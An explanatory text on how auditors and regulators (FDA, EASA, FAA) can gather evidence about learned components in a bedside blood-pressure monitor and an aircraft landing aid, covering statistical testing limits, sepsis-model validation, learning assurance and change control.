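After 100 approaches without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. For a large number of approaches n, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 approaches without a failure support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%.

The 95% means that a landing aid with a failure probability above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that the landing aid's failure probability is below the limit also depends on what the auditor believed before the test, so it may not be 95%.

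The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. The table applies it to the FAA's limits for large passenger aircraft, assuming every unit runs day and night.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
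| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Regulators do not ask for software to be tested this way. They judge it by its development records. The table is also optimistic. The landing aid works for only a few minutes of each flight, so hours in cruise would not count. A single failure raises the required total from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the maker then retrains the network to fix the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the retrained network is a new one.

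At the easier end of the table, testing can work even for a learned component. Pai analyses a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A failure counts as minor because the pilots are also looking out of the window. In his safety analysis, Pai sets an effective limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned sign detector, half an earlier figure because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. If that is the chance of missing one sign, about 15,000 encounters without a miss would support it. The system examines 12 images of each sign before it decides, but an auditor should count them as one trial, since glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next.

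### Counting missed falls

The bedside monitor is much easier to test than a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Nobody expects the monitor to catch every dangerous fall in blood pressure, and it misses them often enough for testers to count the misses.

Suppose the monitor catches 450 of 500 dangerous falls. The best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, and Wilson's method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 92%. If an auditor repeated the study many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The specification requires the monitor to catch 90% of dangerous falls. This result does not establish that it does, because a true rate of 88% would also fit the data. If the monitor caught 372 of 400 (93%), the bottom of the interval would be just above 90%.

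Suppose 20 of the 500 falls happened to patients with irregular heartbeats, and the monitor caught 18 of them. That is also 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the results are consistent with the monitor missing almost three in ten of these patients' falls. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the auditor needs about four times as many falls from these patients to halve it.

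Testing a few hundred well-chosen cases can settle many of the claims that matter for a diagnostic or monitoring device, but no realistic number of flights is enough to verify a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### The case against testing for very rare failures

Two papers from 1993 are the standard references on this limit. Both are about conventional software.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that it is not feasible to measure how reliable such software is.

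1. Software that people's lives depend on needs a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.
2. The inputs that trigger a program's faults arrive unpredictably, so its failures have a rate that someone could in principle measure.
3. Measuring such a low rate by running the software takes far too long.
4. Extrapolating from the progress of debugging does not save enough time.
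5. Combining several less reliable programs does not help either, because nobody can show that they fail independently.
6. So either the requirement must come down, or engineers must give up on establishing it by experiment.

A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Even if a company tested 10,000 copies at the same time, it would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

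Butler and Finelli examined published debugging data on a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after engineers had removed one bug and 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability an aircraft needs, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. This estimate optimistically assumes that the trend continues perfectly.

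Their argument about combining programs matters most for learned components, because developers may be tempted to train three networks and use the majority output. If three programs each failed independently once in a million inputs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Three landing aid networks trained on the same images might well all be wrong about the same hazy runway. Testing cannot rule out such shared failures in more reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times more often than independence implies. A company could test them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure.

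Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They started from the premise that if society sets numerical limits on risk, someone should have to demonstrate that software meets them. Under their assumptions, an observer who knows only that software has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failure.

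Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether other evidence could close the gap. A developer's good record gives only limited confidence. If a method has produced adequate software all eight times it was used, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it will work the ninth time is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. This estimate also assumes that the ninth project resembles the others, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure the resemblance. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining this evidence with testing gives more confidence, but they thought the improvement would fall well short of what the most critical systems need.

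Neither paper shows that such software is unsafe. Some of it may be extremely reliable, but nobody could know that until it had been in service for a very long time.

Butler and Finelli doubted that statistical methods should be the basis for validating this kind of software at all, while Littlewood and Strigini wanted to keep estimating failure probabilities and be honest about how little evidence supports them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that some people had used their argument to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without a failure probability. They also denied ever having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, and said the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. That seems right, and it is why the conclusions about the monitor and the landing aid differ so much.

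### Starting with other evidence

An auditor usually knows something about the system before testing it, which the calculations so far mostly ignore. The maker may have verified parts of the system or run it in a simulator, and Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the test results. But the auditor then has to express her prior beliefs as a complete probability distribution, and may include assumptions she has no evidence for.

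Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version for self-driving cars. The assessor makes only a limited statement, for example that she is 90% confident the failure rate is no higher than some very low target ε. The method then searches all the distributions that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the product. When there have been no failures in n trials, her confidence that the rate is within the required limit p is about

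θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is her confidence at the start. The formula puts all of her doubt just above the limit, where a bad product is hardest to tell from a good one.

Human drivers in the US had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The ordinary bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, but one who begins only 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the ordinary bound requires.

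The same formula gives a more extreme result for the landing aid. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any test flights, that the system fails no more than once in 100 billion hours. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, she needs about 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years on one unit, instead of 3 billion hours. If she begins 95% confident, she needs no test flights. For a limit this strict, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence, so an auditor's time is better spent examining that evidence.

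Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, and from the record of similar systems verified the same way. That could work for the ordinary software around the landing aid's network, but the network belongs to a class of products with a much shorter record.

The trials may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to assessors who doubt that the trials are independent. They found that unless an assessor has a certain amount of confidence before testing begins, good results will eventually lower it. In some cases a perfect record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures. This can happen because a long clean run is also what one would see if failures came in clusters and the test had missed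 the clusters. For example, a hundred landings at the same airfield in one week of good weather are weak evidence about landings in bad weather.

### Learning in service

Aircraft in service build up hours much faster than test aircraft, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how regulators could use those hours as evidence. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its life, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. The regulator therefore starts by asking for confidence in only the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing goes wrong, those months become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on.

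This makes the first claim smaller, but the way the software was developed must still give a reasonable probability that it has no faults. The method also makes the first passengers part of the trial. Someone has to collect and investigate every failure. The software also has to stay the same or change very little, so a network that its maker retrains every few months may never build up a long record.

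### Asking less of each part

Littlewood and Strigini also recommended designing systems so that no single piece of software needs an extremely low failure rate. They cited British nuclear guidance, which did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate equipment.

For the landing aid, this might mean a second system that checks the network's estimates. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and the check misses one such error in 10,000, the combination lets one through every billion hours. Testing the network for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, and the check on about 30,000 errors without a miss, would support those two figures. Multiplying them is valid only if the check catches the network's real errors at least as reliably as the test errors.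 If both systems use the same camera, a dirty lens could make both fail at once. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs also applies here, but it is weaker if the check uses different sensors and works on a different principle.

Standards differ on whether developers should quantify software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worried that standards would therefore never require quantification, and that developers who only follow the standard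 would miss chances to reduce risk.

### Whether the trials resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the trials are representative. If the landing aid succeeds on 3,000 approaches to dry desert runways, the 0.1% bound applies only to approaches of that kind.

Zhao and colleagues also quantify this problem. Suppose a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver there. The company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, she needs no further miles. She needs about 19 million if she is 99% confident, and about 170 million if she is 80% confident. The last figure is higher than the first city required because her strong evidence about the car's design was tied to that city.

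Old evidence counted for even less in a more recent example, from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026). Running 200 scenarios in the new conditions without a failure gave 84.4% confidence that the failure rate was no more than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised this to only 89.9%, and the benefit was levelling off. To extend the landing aid's operating domain to snowy runways, its maker should expect to fly many approaches in snow.

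### A sepsis model outside its maker's tests

The best-known medical case is a sepsis prediction model that Epic built into the electronic records software it sells to hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients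 with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

The researchers needed the model's scores and good patient records for this, and did not need its internal coefficients.

Part of the gap came from what they counted. They got the AUC of 0.63 by counting each hospital stay as one case. When they instead scored individual predictions over the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside studies of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. An auditor who wants to compare her result with a maker's claim has to count cases the same way the maker did.

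These figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression formula with fixed coefficients. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a large set of decision trees and a different definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement. But accuracy varied a lot between institutions, and the model still raised many false alerts.

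After local training, two hospitals that both bought version 2 run different models, so a good result from an outside test at one hospital is weaker evidence about the model at the other. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

### What authorised devices have behind them

The FDA had not reviewed Epic's model when hospitals adopted it. Devices the agency has authorised should have better evidence, but the public record often contains little of it.

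In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 AI-enabled devices. About half of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and about a quarter explicitly stated that there had been none. Among the devices with a study, fewer than a third had results reported by sex, and about a quarter by age. The summaries leave out some of what companies send the FDA, so the regulator may have seen more evidence, but a hospital or an independent auditor usually has only the summaries.

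Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025 that, of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

Early recalls suggest that better tests before sale could have found some faults. The study does not prove this, because a recall can also concern a cable or a screen, and a company that watches its products closely may recall more of them. The 890 devices that were not recalled may be accurate, or nobody may have checked them carefully.

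### Building an independent test set

An auditor who does not want to rely on the maker's tests needs her own test cases. For the monitor, she would first write down the claim, the alert threshold and the result that would count as a failure. If she chooses these after seeing the scores, she can find a threshold that makes almost any monitor look good or bad. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the cut-off determines how often the auditor will fail a good product or pass a bad one. She should weigh the consequences of each mistake when choosing the cut-off.

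She also needs a rule for deciding the right answers that does not depend on the monitor's own score. This is difficult once nurses act on the warnings. If the monitor warns, a nurse gives a drug and the pressure stays up, the warning may have been false or it may have prevented the fall. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem in a car that brakes for a hazard, where a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. For the monitor, the simplest solution is to use recordings from a period when nurses did not receive the warnings.

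Salako and Muhammad also found that logs that record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The auditor should therefore record missed falls and false warnings separately.

**Hidden cases.** The test recordings should come from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and the supplier should not see them. If a patient appears in both the training data and the test, the network may do well because it has already seen that patient. Secrecy also becomes less effective each time the recordings are reused. If the auditor tests ten successive versions on the same 500 recordings and reports each score, the supplier can keep whichever changes raise the score, including some that help only by chance. The auditor should therefore hold some recordings back for the final version. The test should also look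 like ordinary use to the product, since a product may be able to recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars could with official emissions tests.

To estimate a subgroup's detection rate to within about five percentage points when the rate is near 90%, she needs roughly 140 falls from that subgroup. If only 4% of falls happen to patients with irregular heartbeats, a random sample would need about 3,500 falls to include 140 of theirs. She would need fewer falls overall if she sought out these patients deliberately, then weighted their results by their actual share of falls when calculating the overall rate. She should choose the subgroups in advance, because if she compares 20 of them, one will probably look unusual by chance.

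**Altered inputs.** The auditor can add 5 millimetres of mercury to every reading, as a badly adjusted sensor might, or insert the disturbance that appears when a patient moves an arm. For the landing aid, she can add haze, fade the runway markings or smear the lens. If the alteration leaves the true distance unchanged, she knows the right answer and can check whether the estimate moved. But she should not treat 20 altered copies of each of 500 recordings as 10,000 independent trials, because they still come from at most 500 patients.

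**Simulation.** Flying thousands of approaches in bad weather is expensive and dangerous, so much of the landing aid's testing will have to use simulated images. Simulation can produce very many trials. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that checks the results is correct. For example, if the simulator never draws the glare of a low sun on a wet runway, a billion simulated approaches will not show whether the network mistakes that glare for the centreline.

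The auditor can check the simulator by recreating 50 real approaches in it, with the same position, light and weather, and comparing the network's errors in the real and simulated versions. If the real errors are consistently larger, she should not use the simulated failure rate as an estimate of the real one. If the errors are similar, she has some reason to trust the simulator in those conditions, though not in snow if none of the 50 approaches had any.

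## Evidence from data, training and change control

An auditor needs the developer's records to judge whether a set of test images resembles real landing approaches and whether the network had already trained on any of them. For a learned component, those records also have to replace the links from each requirement to the code that meets it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the functions of a learned component as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

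Suppose the landing aid's network must estimate the distance from the centreline to within two metres in daylight. The maker can still derive requirements from this for the images (which sun angles, which runways), for the accuracy of the distances they are labelled with, and for how training penalises errors. It can then measure the trained network's error on images it was not trained on. Nobody can trace the requirement to an individual weight, so the evidence has to come from the data, the training process and the test results.

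### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, in which the developer works down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger pieces. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning puts two Vs side by side to make a W. In the first, the developer turns requirements into data, uses the data to train a network, and verifies that network. In the second, the developer turns the trained network into software for the aircraft and verifies it again. EASA calls this "learning assurance". The concept paper is not law, but it indicates what the agency is likely to expect from companies. One of its worked examples is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean, which is much like the landing aid.

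The maker first plans how to meet each objective, then writes requirements for the network, including how it should recognise images from outside its operating domain. The maker defines that domain as a list of parameters with ranges, such as height, sun angle, visibility and runway width. Some parameters describe the camera, for example blur from vibration. Specialists review the ranges. Any requirement that first appears during this work goes to the safety engineers, as a derived requirement does under DO-178C.

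Requirements on the data have no close equivalent in ordinary software. The maker has to specify where images may come from, how accurate their labels must be, how they may be processed and how completely they must cover the domain. Label accuracy can determine whether a test is able to show that the network is accurate enough. If the equipment that recorded the aircraft's position was wrong by up to 1.5 metres, the network's estimates must be within 0.5 metres of the labels to show that they are within 2 metres of the true position.

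Next the maker collects, labels and cleans the images, and divides them into three sets. It trains the network on one, uses the second to choose between versions, and keeps the third for the final test. (Machine learning engineers call the second the "validation" set, but regulators use "validation" to mean something quite different.) For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. Taken literally, that isn't strict enough for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are different data points but almost the same picture. The maker should therefore keep all the frames from an approach, and preferably all those from an airfield, in the same set.

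To check that the images cover the domain, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Suppose the landing aid has ten parameters and the maker splits each into five ranges. That makes 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, boxes, and putting 20 images in each would take about 195 million images. Many boxes describe impossible or irrelevant conditions, but somebody has to identify them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this kind of evidence a significant engineering hurdle. EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes a lot of expert work.

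EASA expects tests of the network's performance to cover every pair of parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, make 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in all. Since one image covers a combination for all 45 pairs, a few dozen well-chosen images could cover every combination. But those images might never show a low sun, a wet runway and worn markings together, and the network could fail under those conditions. Elsewhere, EASA goes beyond pairs and requires the maker to check across the whole domain that small disturbances, such as camera noise, do not upset the estimates.

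Before training, the maker records the network's structure, the learning method, how it sets the starting weights, and the hardware and software it will use. It also has to confirm that the network will not go on learning in service, which EASA does not accept at present. And it must give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network could do on new images than on the ones it trained on. One classic bound in the concept paper is

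gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N]

where N is the number of training images, d measures how many different patterns a network of this structure could fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Count an error as any estimate more than two metres out. With a million images, a d of 100,000 and a δ of 5%, the bound comes to 0.55. So if the network is wrong on 1% of its training images, the maker can promise only that it will be wrong on fewer than 56% of new ones. Bringing the bound down to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images.

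EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often useless for neural networks, and lets the maker calculate one from test data instead. With a standard formula, the maker needs about 15,000 independent test images for the same one-point gap. That is feasible, but it amounts to the statistical testing described in the previous section, and it also depends on whether the images resemble real use.

During training, the maker records the error curves, the results on the validation set, and any trimming or rounding of the weights. Then it runs the final test. If the network does badly and the maker changes the data or settings in response, it may have to collect a new test set. The maker also tests each requirement, runs the network on images with fog or snow and images from outside the domain, and searches for small input changes that cause large errors. It repeats the training with slightly different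 data and starting weights to see how much the result varies. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), statistical tests alone cannot satisfy these objectives.

In the second V, the maker converts the network for the aircraft's computer, develops the surrounding software under DO-178C, and repeats the main tests with the real hardware and camera. Finally, the maker checks whether the domain still makes sense, whether the test set covers it, and whether each test tested its requirement.

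### What the authority would see

Most of these objectives require the maker to describe, document or record something. The maker must keep the collected images, the three data sets and the processing tools under configuration management, meaning that each has a version number and can be retrieved years later.

The maker's archive also contains the weights. EASA wants the finished model described in enough detail for engineers to implement it, which requires the weights. But none of the learning assurance objectives requires the maker to send the weights to the authority, and none concerns the value of any particular weight. The objectives cover the weights only as part of a model that the maker must identify, test and keep unchanged.

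An EASA reviewer could instead sample the data, much as FAA reviewers sample requirements and code. Suppose she picks 200 training images at random, compares their labels with the flight recordings, and finds three wrong. In a set of 300,000 images, that suggests roughly 1,500 to 13,000 wrong labels. A programmer can usually work out what a wrong line of code does, but to learn what a few thousand wrong labels did, the maker would have to correct them, retrain and compare the two models.

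It is still unclear how much reviewers will ask to see. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask themselves what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and "What can be reviewed directly, and what may need independent assessment?"

### Where the aviation rules stand

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. It responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a general framework for all of aviation. The agency described parts of it for Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations would have to show that their data represent the operating domain, keep data traceable and data sets independent, monitor performance in service, and keep records that investigators can use. Networks could learn only offline, and each update would go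 through a documented change process. At first EASA would also limit how critical a learned component's function could be, which could rule out a landing aid that steers the aircraft in fog.

The proposal is not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for particular domains, such as aircraft design. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026, but in September AVweb still described it as forthcoming. EASA (2026) has also released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that work with little or no human involvement.

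The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, its standard would exclude almost any neural network, including the one in the landing aid. EASA's framework could allow a network that nobody can understand, provided there is enough evidence about how the maker built it and how it behaves.

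The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027. If EASA and the FAA accept the standard, it could do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

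The FAA has not published anything as detailed as EASA's W. In its July 2024 roadmap, it distinguished networks whose weights stay fixed from networks that keep learning, and said it would move step by step, starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap sets no certification requirements, so for now an American maker of a landing aid has to agree with the FAA on what evidence is sufficient. The difficulty is also technical. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

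### What the FDA asks about a learned component

The FDA has more experience, having authorised hundreds of devices with learned components. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what companies should submit for such devices. The guidance was still a draft at the end of 2025, and finalising it was on the agency's list of priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2026.

For the bedside monitor, the FDA would want to know which hospitals the pressure recordings came from, how the supplier cleaned them, who decided whether each patient's pressure had really fallen, and how the supplier kept training and test recordings apart. It would also want to know how well the recordings represent the patients on whom nurses will use the monitor. One reason to ask about hospitals is that a network can do worse on data from hospitals outside its training set. In a 2018 study in PLOS Medicine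 by John Zech and colleagues, networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on images from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and since pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, this helped predict whether the image was labelled as pneumonia.

The description of the model covers its inputs and outputs, its structure, the training method, the loss function, and how the developer chose thresholds such as the monitor's 0.8. If the developer started from a network trained by someone else, the FDA asks what data that network was trained on. The developer does not have to send the FDA the trained network to run.

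The FDA asks for performance results with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients. It may also want evidence about how people use the output, because a nurse who gets 30 false warnings in a shift may stop responding to the true ones.

The FDA's draft guidance covers much the same topics as EASA's W-shaped process, but in less detail on method. It does not ask for a generalisation bound or for the operating domain to be divided into boxes. It puts more weight on clinical results, which suits a device that fails often enough for its failures to be counted.

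### Updates agreed in advance

A manufacturer that improves a learned component often has to go back to the FDA before releasing the new version. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve some changes beforehand, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can make those changes without a new submission.

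Suppose the monitor's manufacturer and its supplier want to retrain the network every year with more recordings of irregular heartbeats. The inputs, the patients and the ten-minute warning stay the same. Under the plan, each new version must catch at least 372 of 400 dangerous falls in recordings that nobody has used before, and raise no more false warnings than the old version. The manufacturer can release only versions that pass, and it records any failures.

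Suppose the retrained network is good at predicting cardiac arrest an hour ahead. The manufacturer still cannot release that feature under the plan, because it is a new medical claim with risks the FDA has not assessed. The FDA described a similar pair of cases in a 2019 discussion paper. Intensive care software could reduce its false alarms under an agreed plan, but a new claim to predict a patient's deterioration 15 minutes ahead would need a new review.

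A network that truly catches 93% of falls will miss the pass mark of 372 nearly half the time by chance. A network that truly catches slightly under 90%, which is below its specification, will pass about once in 40 tries. If the plan allows the supplier to train ten versions and test each on fresh recordings, and all ten are just below specification, the chance that at least one passes rises to about one in five. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one on sale passed.

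The evidence EASA requires after a change depends on what changed. If the landing aid's maker wants approval for another airport, it has to collect and label images there and test the network again. If it only moves the network to a new processor, it can keep the images and training records but must repeat the tests on the new hardware. In both cases, it repeats the final check that its verification was complete.

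### Watching the device after sale

A learned component can get worse without anyone changing it. A hospital might buy new pressure sensors or start admitting older patients, and the network's training recordings would then match the ward less closely. The FDA's 2025 draft suggests that companies include a plan for monitoring performance, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The EU's 2017 regulation already requires the manufacturer of a class IIb device to write up, at least once a year, what it has learned about the device's safety in use.

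The number of warnings is the simplest thing to watch. If the monitor gave six per 100 patient-days last year and gives nine this year, something has changed, but the change may be in the patients rather than the network. To find out whether the network is missing falls, someone has to go back through the records and decide which falls were real.

That takes time in a single hospital. Suppose a monitor's detection rate drops from 93% to 85% in a unit with ten confirmed falls a month. Over six months, staff would expect about nine misses instead of four, which could just about be bad luck. A manufacturer that pooled results from 20 such hospitals would expect about 30 misses instead of 14 in the first month, and would have good reason to investigate. The manufacturer is therefore much better placed to notice the drop than any single hospital, but only if the hospitals share their results.

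### When the model belongs to another company

All of this assumes that somebody with obligations to the regulator has the records. The monitor's manufacturer bought its network as a compiled library, and EASA has a procedure for the equivalent case in aviation. The buyer prepares its own test data, analyses whether the model fits the purpose, switches off functions it does not need, and tests the model on the equipment that will fly. It may rely on the supplier's documents for the training history. If these are inadequate, the objectives on training apply to the buyer, who usually cannot meet them without the supplier's help. The buyer therefore has a strong reason to demand good documents before signing the contract.

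The buyer of a library at least has a fixed copy to test and keep. Suppose instead that the monitor's manufacturer adds a feature that sends the patient's overnight record to a large language model on another company's servers, which writes a short summary for the next nurse. The manufacturer can only query the model, and only the version the provider is currently running. It has no copy to archive and might not be able to repeat last year's tests. It probably cannot answer the FDA's question about the training data either, because another company trained the network. The agency's briefing paper for a November 2024 public meeting on generative AI devices raised the concern that a manufacturer may know little about a model it has built on and may not control changes to it.

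The manufacturer can insist on a contract that fixes the model version and requires a year's notice before the provider withdraws it. The manufacturer can also run the same 200 stored cases every morning and compare the summaries. If an unannounced change spoils 2% of summaries, the 200 cases will include at least one spoiled summary about 98% of the time, but if it spoils one in 1,000, they will include none about 82% of the time. Differences in wording also complicate the comparison, because a language model may word the same summary differently on two mornings when nothing has changed.

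An ordinary program in the monitor could compare every pressure in the summary with the stored readings and reject any text in which they disagree. It would catch invented numbers, but it would miss a summary that leaves out the most important fall in pressure of the night unless the programmers gave it a rule for which falls must appear. A change control plan would be hard to use here, because the manufacturer has to describe the changes in advance but the provider decides what they will be.

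In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed a competency assessment for generative AI devices. This kind of examination suits a manufacturer that has neither the model's source code nor its weights, because it requires only query access. It also suits models with too many capabilities to write a requirement for each.

Passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a nurse. A nurse who passes has also spent years working under supervision, and examiners know from long experience how people who pass go on to perform. A language model may have been trained on the examination questions, and the monitor's manufacturer cannot search the provider's data to find out. The model might answer every question about low blood pressure correctly and still omit a three-minute drop in pressure from a summary. If the provider replaces the model the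 following week, the result no longer applies to the product.

### Does a sound process give a sound model?

The regulators' approach rests on the assumption that a developer who handles data, training and testing well will produce a good network. Aviation has relied on a similar assumption about conventional software for decades, and even there nobody has shown how much each objective contributes.

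The best argument for process evidence is that test results are hard to interpret without it. A score of 93% is weaker evidence if the supplier tried 40 versions on the test recordings than if it kept them locked away during development. An outsider with query access cannot tell these cases apart, but someone who reads the training log can. The records can also rule out particular faults, such as the same patients appearing in both training and test data. EASA and the FDA expect the developer to measure the finished network as well as show good conduct during development.

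The best argument against relying on development records is that the same process can produce networks that look equally good but behave differently. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several copies of a network with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their results varied much more on kinds of images or patients absent from training. For example, copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed noticeably differently on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The development records for all the copies would have been practically identical, so a reviewer could not have used them to pick the best one.

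Training data determine how a network behaves near the examples, but its behavior elsewhere depends partly on chance. Code written from a detailed design leaves much less room for such variation, because the design specifies what the code should do in each case.

EASA's requirement to repeat the training and study the variation can reveal some of the gaps in the training data. If the landing aid's maker trains ten networks and they agree to within half a metre in clear weather but differ by eight metres in haze, the images did not determine how the network should behave in haze. The maker can then add hazy images or remove haze from the operating domain. Disagreement shows a gap more reliably than agreement shows that there is none, because networks that learned from the same images may share a mistake.

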